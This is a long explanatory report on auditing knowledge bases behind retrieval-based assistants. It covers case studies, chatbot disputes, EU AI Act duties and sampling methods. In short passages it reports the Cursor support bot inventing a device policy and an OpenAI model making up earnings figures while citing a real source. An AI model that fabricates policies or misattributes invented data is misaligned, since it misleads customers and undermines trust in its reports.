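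Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, emphasizes character and virtue, which Mowshowitz contrasts with OpenAI's rules of action. A model with good judgment might object to a misleading instruction that no rule anticipated, but a business would find its responses harder to predict. Neither approach would show the model that a report is missing from the collection.

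Written rules also describe intended behavior, which may differ from what a model does. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". An organization that wants to know how its assistant handles a misleading instruction should test it with one.

### Whether a model could notice an omission

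If a search would return the same eight passages from an honest collection as from a filtered one, no model, however capable, could tell from the passages alone which collection they came from, because they don't contain that information. In practice, though, people who remove documents often leave traces.

The heater reports might be numbered 1 to 10, with 4 and 7 missing. One of them might mention "the overheating seen in the previous test", or a budget might show that the company paid for ten tests. A model that received these clues could reasonably answer that it has eight of what seem to be ten reports and doesn't know the results of the other two tests. But a search about heater safety is unlikely to return a budget line, so someone would have to tell the system to look for gaps.

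Trained knowledge could also help a model recognize a one-sided collection. Heaters usually come with warnings and limitations, so a model that has learned about many of them should recognize that a collection containing only praise is unusual. If the product is well known, the model might also have learned of a recall. But many honest product pages contain only praise too, and if an assistant warned about all of them, customers would soon learn to ignore the warning. If the builder has restricted the assistant to the documents, it may not mention the recall.

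A researcher could measure how well models detect slanted omissions by making two shorter versions of a complete collection. One would leave out the unfavorable documents, and the other would leave out the same number at random. A model that can detect slant should raise doubts more often about the first version than the second. Without the random version, a model that raises doubts about every incomplete collection would appear to detect slant.

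Honest organizations could make the problem easier by giving the assistant a list of what the collection leaves out and why. The retailer's assistant could then reply, "The heater passed eight of its ten safety tests. I don't have the reports on the other two, so please ask our product safety team." A dishonest retailer could just as easily leave the removed reports off the list, but the list would then be a false statement about the collection, which an employee or auditor could check.

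## Evidence from deployed systems and disputes

Outsiders rarely get to inspect an organization's knowledge base, so most of what they know about assistants in daily use comes from results that operators publish and from disputes with people who acted on a wrong answer. Both kinds of record are more useful if they show where the error began. In a source error, the document was wrong, outdated or missing. In a search error, a good document existed but did not reach the model. In a generation error, the model had the right passage but misused it or added a claim of its own.

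### LinkedIn's support assistant

LinkedIn has described its support assistant in unusual detail. Software collects help articles, learning content and product documentation, splits them into passages, and labels each document with its product, language and snapshot date. The assistant searches only the latest snapshot, but LinkedIn keeps the earlier ones. Engineers should therefore be able to repeat a search on the snapshot in use when the assistant gave a disputed answer, and see what it could have found.

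A fault in the index can affect many answers at once. When bad data got into LinkedIn's search index, rebuilding it took hours. The engineers redirected questions to a pool of content they knew was safe, which cut the recovery time to minutes.

In August 2026 Wang and colleagues reported a two-week test on live support traffic. LinkedIn assigned half the users at random to its older assistant, which had a handwritten prompt and a fixed search procedure. The other half got a version that decides when to search. Software rewrites this version's prompt about once a week, keeping the wordings that an AI judge scores highest.

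| Measure | Older assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Product and technical questions resolved without a person | 33.7% | 42.7% |
| Cancellations completed without a person | 61.9% | 66.6% |
| Requests sent to the right team of staff | 38.2% | 68.8% |

The first two rows cover about 89,000 and 41,000 conversations, so chance can't explain the gains. But LinkedIn changed the prompt, the search and the evaluation process together, so the test can't separate their effects.

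It also can't show that the answers were right. A conversation counts toward the first row if it ended without a handoff to a person. If the retailer's customer hears "30 days", thanks the assistant and leaves, the conversation counts as a success whether or not that answer is right. Customer satisfaction and thumbs-down ratings did not get worse in LinkedIn's test, which is mildly reassuring, but people can only mark down errors they notice. Only the last row compares the assistant's choices with known right answers. It is based on 356 labelled decisions per version, all about where to send a customer rather than what to tell them.

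In a separate test on 100 past support conversations, LinkedIn checked whether the retrieved articles supported the claims in each answer. With ordinary RAG, 5.3% of answers contained an unsupported claim, compared with less than 0.1% with the full system. The engineers ran each conversation several times, but the test still covered only 100 different problems. Even if the system had made no errors on any of them, its error rate on new problems could be as high as 3%.

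This test measures generation errors, so it would miss an outdated help article. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if the collection lacks an authoritative document, their system can avoid making up an answer but can't produce the right one.

### Fifty questions at a French laboratory

It is easier to see where errors begin in a smaller project. *An Agile Method for Implementing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Tools in Industrial SMEs* (Bourdin, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant at an environmental testing laboratory in France with about 200 employees. The assistant used nine documents of operating procedures, 137 pages in all, to answer questions. Its two developers had never built a RAG system before.

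Employees wrote 42 realistic questions, and the team added eight that the documents could not answer. An employee with more than 20 years' experience supplied the expected answers. The first version, which used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, got 17 right and 14 wrong. The other 19 were partial answers or replies that it did not know, which the team called acceptable. The developers traced the errors and made six changes, starting with the most frequent problem.

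| Problem | Stage | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Software cut a spreadsheet into pieces without column headings | Preparing documents | One row per passage, with its headings |
| The embedding model effectively ignored rare words | Search | Added keyword search |
| A second spreadsheet used crosses and colors to convey information | Preparing documents | Rewrote it by hand as sentences |
| Some cuts fell inside key sentences | Preparing documents | Cut at section breaks |
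| The model answered from its training | Generation | Told it to use only the information provided |
| The search missed useful passages | Search | Retrieved more passages |

Five of the six changes concerned the information that reached the model. The laboratory already had this information in spreadsheets that people could read but the software could not. A company that blamed the model for these errors might have bought a more expensive one and seen little improvement.

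Afterwards the assistant gave 44 correct answers, 7 acceptable ones and no wrong ones. (These add up to 51, although the set had 50 questions.) The team had tuned the system on the same questions it used for scoring, so the result overstates the system's accuracy. In the first week of real use, employees found two more questions that the assistant got wrong.

Telling the model to use only the information provided improved its answers overall, but turned three right answers into statements of uncertainty. The model had probably reached those three by drawing on its training or by reading more into a passage than the text supported. For a laboratory that above all wants no instruction to contradict its procedures, it seems worth losing three good answers to prevent several bad ones. If the model knew the three answers and the documents didn't contain them, the laboratory has also found three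 gaps that its content owner could fill.

The scoring counted an answer as right if it matched the documents, so it could not reveal a faulty procedure. If the staff had quietly stopped following a step, an assistant that repeated the step would still have passed. The experienced employee might have noticed, but nobody had asked to compare the assistant's answers with what that employee knew.

### Judging support answers at Dell

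Chhabra, Medrano and Verma (2026), in *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems*, wanted scores that Dell's engineers could use to decide what to repair. An AI judge reads the customer's problem, the conversation so far, the retrieved passages and the answer, then gives eight scores. Two rate the search on whether the passages contain the needed facts and whether they cover everything required. The others include whether the passages support the answer, whether the answer copies commands and error codes exactly, and whether its steps would probably resolve the case.

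Dell compared two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-120b, on 469 real support cases with the same search results. On the longer questions, Llama scored higher on a conventional measure of faithfulness (0.81 to 0.60), but gpt-oss scored higher on Dell's combined measure (0.81 to 0.71) and on its measure of resolving the case (0.82 to 0.68). A company that chose by faithfulness alone would have picked the model whose advice the judge rated less likely to fix the problem. On short questions, the difference in the combined score was small enough to be chance.

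The two methods disagreed even about faithfulness. On Dell's own faithfulness score, gpt-oss was slightly ahead on the longer questions, 0.76 to 0.71. When two experts reviewed 60 answers, their verdicts matched the judge's 84% to 91% of the time, depending on the score, so the judge's verdicts aren't arbitrary.

The scores separate search errors from generation errors fairly well. If the search scores are low, engineers should work on the search. If the search scores are high but the answer lacks support, they should look at the model. The scores don't detect errors in the sources themselves, because the judge may use only the material it receives.

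### The UK government's trials

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other public services. The Government Digital Service, which runs the UK government's website, built the first prototype in 2023. Its *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes an early trial. Experts assessed the system's answers and the pages it retrieved before the agency invited 1,000 people to use it. According to Government Transformation's *Government chatbot trial reveals accuracy issues*, 70% of users found the answers useful and 65% were satisfied, but the trial also exposed problems with accuracy and reliability.

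Two more pilots followed. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version, and in the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the government's app. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published government content. Many of the inaccurate answers covered only part of the question.

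The assistant answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to the answers it gave, then about 79 of every 100 such questions got a fully accurate answer, 9 got a flawed one and 12 got none.

Users' opinions changed much less than the assistant's accuracy did. In the later survey, 73% found it useful and 64% were satisfied, almost the same as in the first trial. The later figures seem to come from only 45 responses, so they could be off by about 13 points either way. Even so, people who ask about a benefit can seldom tell when the answer leaves out an exception, so an organization that judges an assistant by satisfaction alone may miss such errors.

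The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists separate tests for whether an answer follows the retrieved text and whether its facts match GOV.UK. An answer that passes the first test but fails the second probably came from the wrong page, which suggests a fault in the search. The Government Digital Service has not published how many errors are of each type. Both tests use GOV.UK as the standard, so neither would catch a mistake in the guidance itself. To reduce the risk from old pages, the system filters content by metadata and ranks some document types above others.

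An AI system can give an incomplete answer even when its source is authoritative. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* discusses a reported case in which a chatbot, apparently GOV.UK Chat, did not mention a threshold or ask for the information needed to tell whether it applied. The source material was sound, so the fault was in the search or the generation, but the account is second-hand and does not show which.

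These accuracy figures come from the organization that built the system. Lloyd (2026) says in *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, that the assessment also includes independent evaluation. The figures matter more now that the tool is public. Trendall (2026) reports in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that the government's app had 563,000 registered users when the tool became available there in May 2026. If a tenth of them asked one question each, about 5,000 answers would be flawed at the pilot rates.

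### Legal research tools

Legal research tools have been tested more independently. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), a Stanford-led group, put more than 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. *Hallucination-Free?* reports that the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. The group counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. This definition is broader than LinkedIn's and does cover errors from outdated sources.

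One of their examples is an error of this kind. When asked about the legal standard for abortion restrictions, a LexisNexis tool described the "undue burden" test from *Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The old opinion is a genuine document that a legal database has to keep, so the tool had to identify it as no longer applicable.

Both companies have since rebuilt their products around newer models that search in several steps, so the 2024 percentages are weak evidence of how the current products perform. The problem of overruled cases remains, because no provider can solve it by deleting those cases from its database.

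### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known dispute over a chatbot's answer began after Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". But the words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

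Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within a week. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the linked page. The airline still would not pay, and Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply. It also found that Air Canada had not explained why its bereavement page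 deserved more trust than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been negligent in making it, that relying on it was reasonable, and that doing so caused a loss. Rivers found all five and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02. (The fares, charges and taxes listed in the decision give damages of $670.88. Two of its additions are wrong by $10 each, both in the airline's favor.)

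The cause of the chatbot's error is unknown. People often cite the case as an example of an AI making things up, and PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) calls the policy "fabricated", but the decision does not establish that. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The reply may well have been a script that an employee wrote, perhaps from an earlier policy, in which case the source was at fault and no language model was involved.

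The decision is a modest precedent. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court, and Lerners LLP's *It was my chatbot not me* notes that the tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the lawyer Sookman (2024) considers the decision an incremental step from earlier law on liability for pre-programmed tools.

Its reasoning would still worry a company with an untidy knowledge base. Suppose the retailer had shortened its return period from 60 days to 30 but left the old page up. The assistant tells a customer "60 days", and the customer brings the item back on day 45. Under this reasoning, the retailer could not avoid responsibility by showing that the assistant had faithfully repeated a company document, or that the right rule was on another page. The customer would not have to prove whether the document, the search or the model had failed.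 The retailer would need to find that out only to prevent the same mistake from happening again.

### New York's business chatbot and Cursor's support bot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot for business owners that the city said drew on more than 2,000 city web pages. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup found that it was advising people to break the law. According to its answers, employers could take a share of workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash.

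The reporters tested the chatbot from outside and could not see which passages it had retrieved, so the cause is unknown here too. In two of the errors, the model may have received no relevant passage and applied a rule it had learned from the rest of the country. In much of the United States, a landlord may refuse vouchers and a shop may refuse cash, but New York forbids both. The answer about tips doesn't fit this explanation, since federal law also bars employers from keeping them.

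Cursor, a company that makes an AI programming tool, had a clearer case of an AI inventing a policy. In April 2025 some users found that the program logged them out when they switched computers. One emailed support, and an AI agent signing itself "Sam" replied that the company's security policy limited each subscription to one device. Other users saw the reply online, and some announced that they were canceling. A co-founder, Michael Truell, then wrote that Cursor had no such policy and that its support bot had answered incorrectly.

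By the company's own account, the model made up the rule. A gap in the documents may have contributed, since the logouts were a new and unexplained fault and presumably had no help page. The model generated a plausible reason for them instead of a reply that the cause was unknown.

A model can also attribute an invented answer to a real source. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models, unable to retrieve some earnings figures, made them up and presented them as data from the source the user had asked for. A reader who saw only the answer would have blamed that source for the false figures. Ball (2026), in the technical documentation newsletter *This Week in AI Docs*, relays OpenAI's caution that this was a single instance and does not show how often this happens.

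### The travel credit that expired early

A complaint from autumn 2026 closely resembles Moffatt's. Alison Gil asked United Airlines' chatbot how long a $200 travel credit would last. It answered five years from the date of deposit, and she kept a screenshot. Within weeks, an email from United gave the expiry date as September 27, 2026. She says the airline told her that the real limit was one year and that it could not change the limit.

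NBC 5 Chicago asked United about the case, and Ball summarizes the station's report. United said the chatbot had given "the wrong information for her situation", because the expiry date depends on how a customer received the money. It also pointed to a warning that the chatbot's information may be incomplete. After the inquiry, United sent Gil a $200 travel certificate. No court or tribunal ruled on the case, so it did not settle whether such a warning would protect an airline.

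United's wording suggests that five years may be the right answer for some kinds of credit. If so, the rule was probably in the collection, but the assistant's answer left out its condition. The passage might not have included the condition, the model might have ignored it, or the page itself might have stated the rule too broadly. United has not said which. Whatever the cause, the assistant could have avoided the error by asking how she had received the credit, just as the retailer's assistant would need to ask when a customer placed an order.

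The sponsor of Ball's newsletter issue sells software for verifying company knowledge, so it has a reason to stress unverified documents. United's admission does not depend on that interest.

### Which wrong answers become public

Both airline chatbots promised too much. Such errors tend to come to light because the customer eventually claims what the chatbot offered and the company refuses. When a chatbot promises too little, the error usually goes unnoticed. The retailer's customer who is told "30 days" on day 40 keeps the item and never learns that the real limit was 60. Cursor's invented rule was too strict and still became public, but its users were programmers who compared notes online, and many knew they had been using several computers without trouble.

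Differences in complaint rates could greatly distort a company's picture of its own assistant. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 wrong answers in a year, half too generous and half too strict. If one customer in 50 complains about the generous answers and one in 500 about the strict ones, the company receives 11 complaints, 10 of them about generous answers. It might reasonably conclude that its assistant is too generous and tighten the prompt, even though the errors were evenly split.

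Moffatt and Gil both had screenshots, and a customer without one would have had a much harder time proving their case. The sums were also small enough that many people would have dropped the matter.

Errors made by assistants for staff come to light even less often. An employee who is told the wrong hotel allowance has an expense claim sent back and asks a colleague next time. If the assistant describes a procedure incorrectly, the employee may keep following the incorrect version. Neither outcome leads to a tribunal or a news report, and the employer has little reason to publish the error.

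To catch some of these errors, the French laboratory added a simple "Report Incorrect Answer" button, which sends the question and the reply to the employee responsible for the documents. That employee gives the right answer and checks whether the collection contains it, which shows whether the source was at fault. If the answer is missing, the employee adds it; if it is there, the developers investigate. But people press the button only when they recognize a mistake, and new employees often won't recognize one.

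Checking a sample of answers, whether or not anyone complained about them, avoids this problem. In its web pilot, the Government Digital Service had people review 1,084 questions and their answers. A sample like that can give an error rate, which disputes can't, however many there are. However, operators decide whether to publish the result, and a company whose assistant did badly would probably not publish it.

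Finding the cause of a particular wrong answer also requires a record of the passages the model received. No such record is public for Air Canada, New York, Cursor or United. An organization that keeps dated snapshots, as LinkedIn does, could at least repeat the search, but one that overwrites its pages every night may be unable to explain why its assistant gave a particular answer.

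## Who audits the knowledge base

Snapshots and logs help only if someone reads them. Someone also has to check the documents before a wrong answer starts a dispute. The table shows who could do this work in a large organization. In a small one, the same person may hold several of these roles.

| Who | What they can see | What they are responsible for | What they gain or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content owner | The document and the reasons for the rule | Keeping it correct | Finding an error means admitting it |
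| Records manager | Versions, dates and how long to keep each file | A complete, genuine archive | Little to gain from judging whether a rule still applies |
| AI team | The index, search results and logs | A working assistant | Good scores and few complaints |
| Compliance | Laws, and the policies meant to satisfy them | Preventing breaches | Prefers policies that will look right to a regulator |
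| Internal audit | Most things it asks for | Checking that other people's controls work | Needs findings, but also managers' cooperation |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows | An opinion on an agreed question | Wants to keep the client and its own reputation |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Enforcing the law | Has few staff, so serious harm comes first |
| Staff and customers | Single answers; staff also see how the work gets done | Usually nothing | Want a right answer, but gain little by reporting a wrong one |

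The people who know a page is wrong often can't see that the assistant is using it. The retailer's AI team might notice in its logs that the assistant cited the old returns page 400 times last month, but it has no reason to think the page is out of date. The policy team knows the limit changed in March but never sees the logs. The AI team could fix much of this problem by sending each content owner a monthly list of their most-cited pages.

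Records managers offer limited protection against outdated pages. Under ISO 15489, the international standard for records management, a good record is authentic, reliable, unaltered and usable. The retailer's old page meets these criteria because it is a genuine record of the February policy. But records managers usually know which version replaced which and when, and the AI team needs that information to filter out old pages.

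### When the authors of a policy also certify it

The unit that wrote a policy is the obvious one to confirm that it is correct, because it knows the subject best, but it also has the most to lose by finding a fault. Suppose the retailer asks its complaints team to certify the page that promises a reply within five working days. If the team reports the delays after Christmas, it must explain them or ask to weaken a promise that the trade association requires. It can avoid both by signing the form, and it may not even have to lie, because the form may cover only whether the page shows the approved wording.

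The authors are the right people to confirm what the current rule is, but someone else should check whether the organization follows it.

US bank regulators have dealt for years with a similar conflict between the people who build a financial model and the people who check it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies in April, replaced guidance from 2011. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to understand a model, the independence to stay objective and the standing to get it changed. People who write a policy usually have the expertise but lack the independence. A trainee with a checklist may be independent but has no standing. Rodney Rocha at NASA had the expertise but was unwilling to go over his managers' heads.

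Under the guidance, internal auditors generally evaluate whether the people who do the checking are rigorous and whether staff follow the policies, rather than repeating the checking themselves. A knowledge base therefore needs a reviewer as well as an auditor, because without a reviewer the auditor has no checking to evaluate.

Moving the reviewer to another department isn't enough either. The Federal Reserve says the quality of a check depends on its rigor rather than the organization chart. An independent reviewer who only confirms that every page has a signature would be doing the kind of ceremonial inspection that Meyer and Rowan described.

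A bank can borrow these ideas for its AI assistant, but the guidance doesn't cover the assistant. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is also meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticize a bank just for departing from it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still manage the risks of generative AI under regulators' general expectations. It adds that the regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use generative AI, so more specific guidance may follow.

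### Does Article 10 of the EU AI Act cover retrieved documents?

Article 10 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets quality rules for data. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the text as lawmakers changed it in July. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The organization must also identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance. If these rules applied to a knowledge base, someone would have to look for outdated and missing pages.

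Article 10 covers only high-risk systems. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the main high-risk areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The retailer's returns assistant doesn't fall into any of these, but an assistant that ranked job applicants against the company's hiring policy probably would be high-risk.

On a narrow reading, Article 10 does not cover retrieved documents, even in a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 3* limits training data to data used to train a system by "fitting its learnable parameters", and retrieval does not change those parameters. It defines input data as data that a system receives or acquires and uses to produce an output, which describes a retrieved passage almost exactly.

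The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer (an organization that uses the system) to ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. The rule does not require the data to be complete or free of errors. An outdated page is arguably not relevant to a question about today's policy, but a company could dispute that.

The DSK, the conference of Germany's data protection authorities, supports the technical part of the narrow reading. Its 2025 guidance on RAG, *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode*, explains that retrieval is not comparable to training because the system builds a new prompt each time and the model does not change. But the DSK was applying data protection law and did not rule on Article 10.

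The wide reading is based on the rule's purpose. Lawmakers wanted to stop bad data from producing bad decisions, and a wrong document can produce one as effectively as a wrong training example. Standard Intelligence, an unsigned compliance guide, acknowledges that retrieved documents don't fit neatly into Article 10's categories but argues that organizations should govern them as rigorously as training data. This is sensible advice but weak evidence of what the law requires.

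A draft European standard gives the wide reading a little more support, though a standard can cover more than the law behind it. DIN, the German standards institute, describes the draft, prEN 18284, as covering "any data" used with any AI technology. Davenport (2025), convenor of the group writing the standard, outlined the draft in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The draft has a chapter on maintaining datasets, including retiring them, which the retailer failed to do with its old page.

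Some documents may come under Article 10 on either reading. The Act defines validation data to include data for tuning a system's "non-learnable parameters", and testing data as data for confirming performance before launch. A builder who chooses the passage size by trying questions on the company's documents is arguably using them as validation data. Even then, the duty would apply to the copy the builder used, not to a page someone uploads six months later.

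The narrow reading fits the wording better, and the 2026 amendments kept the phrase "training, validation and testing data sets". The Commission has to publish guidelines on Article 10, which could still change the answer. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission's May draft covered only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on the obligations would come later.

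A provider that escapes Article 10 still has other duties that affect the knowledge base:

| Article | Requirement for high-risk systems | Likely effect on retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Data that is relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors | Disputed, and strongest for documents used in tuning or testing |
| 12 | Automatic logs of events that matter for risk and monitoring | May require a record of what the system retrieved |
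| 15 | An appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life | An assistant that keeps repeating old rules could fall short |
| 26 | Relevant and representative input data, where the deployer controls it | Probably covers the knowledge base |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires certain biometric systems to record which reference database they searched, but it doesn't explicitly require the same of an assistant that searches documents.

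None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The previous deadline for the listed areas was 2 August 2026.

Systems already in use before the new dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Replacing documents probably doesn't count as a design change, so a private company could launch a high-risk assistant in 2027, update its documents every day, and stay outside these rules for years.

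The amendment also strengthened enforcement. The EU's AI Office can demand access to the systems of companies it supervises directly, order those companies to keep data and documents, and appoint independent auditors. A regulator with these powers could examine a knowledge base in a way no customer can.

### Data protection guidance and voluntary standards

The DSK gives the most direct official instruction about knowledge bases, telling organizations to check regularly that their reference documents are of good quality, current and complete. It bases this on the accuracy principle in European data protection law, which covers only personal data, so the instruction would apply to a staff directory or a customer's file but not to the returns policy.

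The DSK also recommends removing distracting text such as headers, footers and page numbers before splitting documents into passages. A builder should check what the headers contain before removing them. If the retailer's old page has "valid until 28 February" in its header, removing it would delete the one line that could have prevented the error.

Voluntary standards mostly deal with an organization's procedures or with training data. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how to run an AI management system, and VDE, a German technical association, lists it among the standards that help with Article 10. A certificate shows that a company has procedures for managing AI, but not that its returns page is correct. CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024) covers data quality "for training and evaluation", so a company could follow it carefully without checking its help center.

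The generative AI profile that NIST, the US standards agency, published in 2024 comes closer. Its suggested actions include verifying that data used for retrieval is grounded and reviewing the sources and citations in a system's output. The profile is voluntary, and organizations choose their own methods.

### An audit, step by step

These rules and standards leave an organization to design most of the audit itself. The table below lists steps that would suit the retailer, with the evidence for each in the last column.

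| Step | What happens | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Someone lists every source the assistant can search and names an owner for each document | Common practice for banks' financial models |
| Validity periods | Owners record when each rule starts and stops applying | Large gains in experiments on tax law and reversed guidance |
| Sample | A reviewer checks random documents against outside evidence | Standard statistics; the UK government reviewed a sample of chatbot answers |
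| Awkward questions | The reviewer asks questions whose true answers embarrass the organization | No test in the studies above |
| Missing topics | The reviewer looks for subjects the collection leaves out | No test in the studies above |
| Logs | The system records which passages led to each answer | Kabra and colleagues tested tracing at Bloomberg |
| Challenges | Staff can contest a page | A French laboratory used a button but did not measure its effect |
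| Independent reviewer | Someone who does not report to the authors runs the checks | Bank guidance recommends independence |

None of these studies tested the whole sequence, so nobody can yet say how many wrong answers it would prevent.

The inventory should name a person, not a department, as the owner of each document, so that someone is responsible for answering questions about it and noticing when a rule changes. It also has to include sources that people forget, such as email templates and old FAQs. When an owner leaves, their manager should take over the documents until there is a new owner.

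It is hard to know how many organizations already do this. A survey asking managers whether their documents have owners will probably overstate the number, since some managers will count a department's name on the page as an owner. Companies that sell document software have an interest in making the situation sound alarming. An organization can get a better figure for itself by drawing 50 pages at random and counting how many name an owner who still works there and how many have a review date that has not passed.

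### How many documents to check

Suppose the retailer's knowledge base has 2,000 documents and a reviewer draws 200 at random. The reviewer looks for evidence on each one outside the knowledge base, since another help page could repeat the same error. The checkout software shows how many days after a purchase the shops accept a return, and the complaints system shows how long replies take.

The reviewer finds that 28 of the 200 documents are wrong or outdated, which is 14%. The usual formula for a 95% range, which Kabra and colleagues also use, is

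p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of documents with errors and n is the number checked. The result is 14% ± 4.8 points, so the true share is probably between 9% and 19%, or roughly 180 to 380 documents. Halving the margin would take about four times as many checks.

The formula fails if the reviewer finds no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. A common substitute is to divide 3 by the number checked, which gives an upper limit on the error rate. If 200 documents are checked and all are clean, up to 1.5% of the collection could still be wrong. The rule also gives the 0.6% upper limit that Kabra and colleagues report after finding no invented links in about 500 answers.

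A simple random sample treats every page as equally important, though customers may ask about returns a thousand times for each question about gift-card fees. The reviewer could use the same 200 checks differently. Suppose the logs show that 100 documents account for 80% of the assistant's citations. The reviewer checks all 100 and finds 3 errors, then draws 100 of the other 1,900 and finds 15. If citations are spread evenly within each group, the share that leads to a faulty document is

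(0.80 × 3%) + (0.20 × 15%) = 5.4%

The margin of error is about 1.4 points, because only the less-used group was sampled. By this estimate about 14% of documents are faulty, but they supply only about 5% of citations. The retailer should fix the three popular pages that afternoon and could archive many of the others.

The reviewer's mistakes could affect the estimate more than sampling error does. If the reviewer misses a third of the errors, the true rate in the simple sample is 21%, not 14%, which is outside the calculated range. A second person could recheck 40 of the documents without seeing the first verdicts, which would give a rough estimate of how many errors the reviewer misses.

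### Awkward questions and missing topics

Sampling documents can't reveal what the collection leaves out. Someone also has to test for gaps by asking questions, preferably ones whose true answers would embarrass the organization. For the retailer, these could include "Has this heater ever failed a safety test?" and "How long do complaints really take in January?" The reviewer should first establish the true answers from test records, regulators' notices and people who do the work.

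Awkward questions may simply be harder, so a poor score on them doesn't prove that the collection is slanted. The reviewer needs to compare that score with one on neutral questions of similar difficulty, such as the heater's power consumption. If the assistant answers 36 of 40 neutral questions correctly but only 22 of 40 awkward ones, the gap is 35 points, with a margin of error of about 18 points. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and the reviewer should look for what the documents omit and who chose them. As with the heater reports, the pattern alone would not show that anyone slanted the collection on purpose.

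The reviewer can estimate how many missing topics nobody has thought to test by comparing lists from different sources. Experienced staff might name 40 topics that customers need help with but the collection doesn't cover. In the logs, the reviewer might find 30 from complaints and unanswered questions, of which 20 are also on the staff's list. The log list therefore includes half of the topics that staff named. If it also includes half of all missing topics, there are about 60 in total. The two lists contain 50 different topics between them, so about ten remain unknown.

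Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that an item on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other, which is doubtful here. Staff may avoid mentioning a product fault that customers have not yet discovered, leaving it off both lists. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum.

### Logs and corrections

A log should record the question, the passages the model received, the version of each document, the prompt and the answer, so a reviewer can trace an error to its cause. Bloomberg's assistant also highlights the exact text behind each citation, so readers can check too. Kabra and colleagues report that the assistant takes about 12 seconds per question, compared with 10 for the ordinary version.

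More than 200 Bloomberg employees used it over five months, and its thumbs-up ratings were 28% better in relative terms than the ordinary system's. The researchers caution that other changes could have contributed. Like other satisfaction scores, the ratings also miss errors users don't notice.

In the EU, organizations will have to keep logs from high-risk AI systems for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. That minimum would be too short for many disputes, such as Moffatt's claim against Air Canada, which the tribunal decided more than a year after the conversation. But logs contain what employees and customers typed, so an organization can't keep them forever without a good reason. One compromise is to delete names early and keep the passages and answers for as long as a customer could bring a claim.

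Decisions about documents need a record as well. Zahweh and colleagues built an upload check that logs every contradiction it detects and how a person settled it. An auditor could use such a log to see whether people always choose one department's version, or whether someone approves a hundred changes in ten minutes.

Employees need an easy way to challenge a page they know is wrong. Sending their reports only to the content owner creates the same conflict of interest as self-certification, so the independent reviewer should get a copy. It would also help to set a deadline for resolving each dispute and to have the assistant warn users that the page is disputed until someone resolves it. Some staff will still expect trouble for criticizing a manager's policy. Anonymous reporting might uncover more problems, but the reviewer couldn't ask for details.

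### Cost, confidentiality and knowledge of the subject

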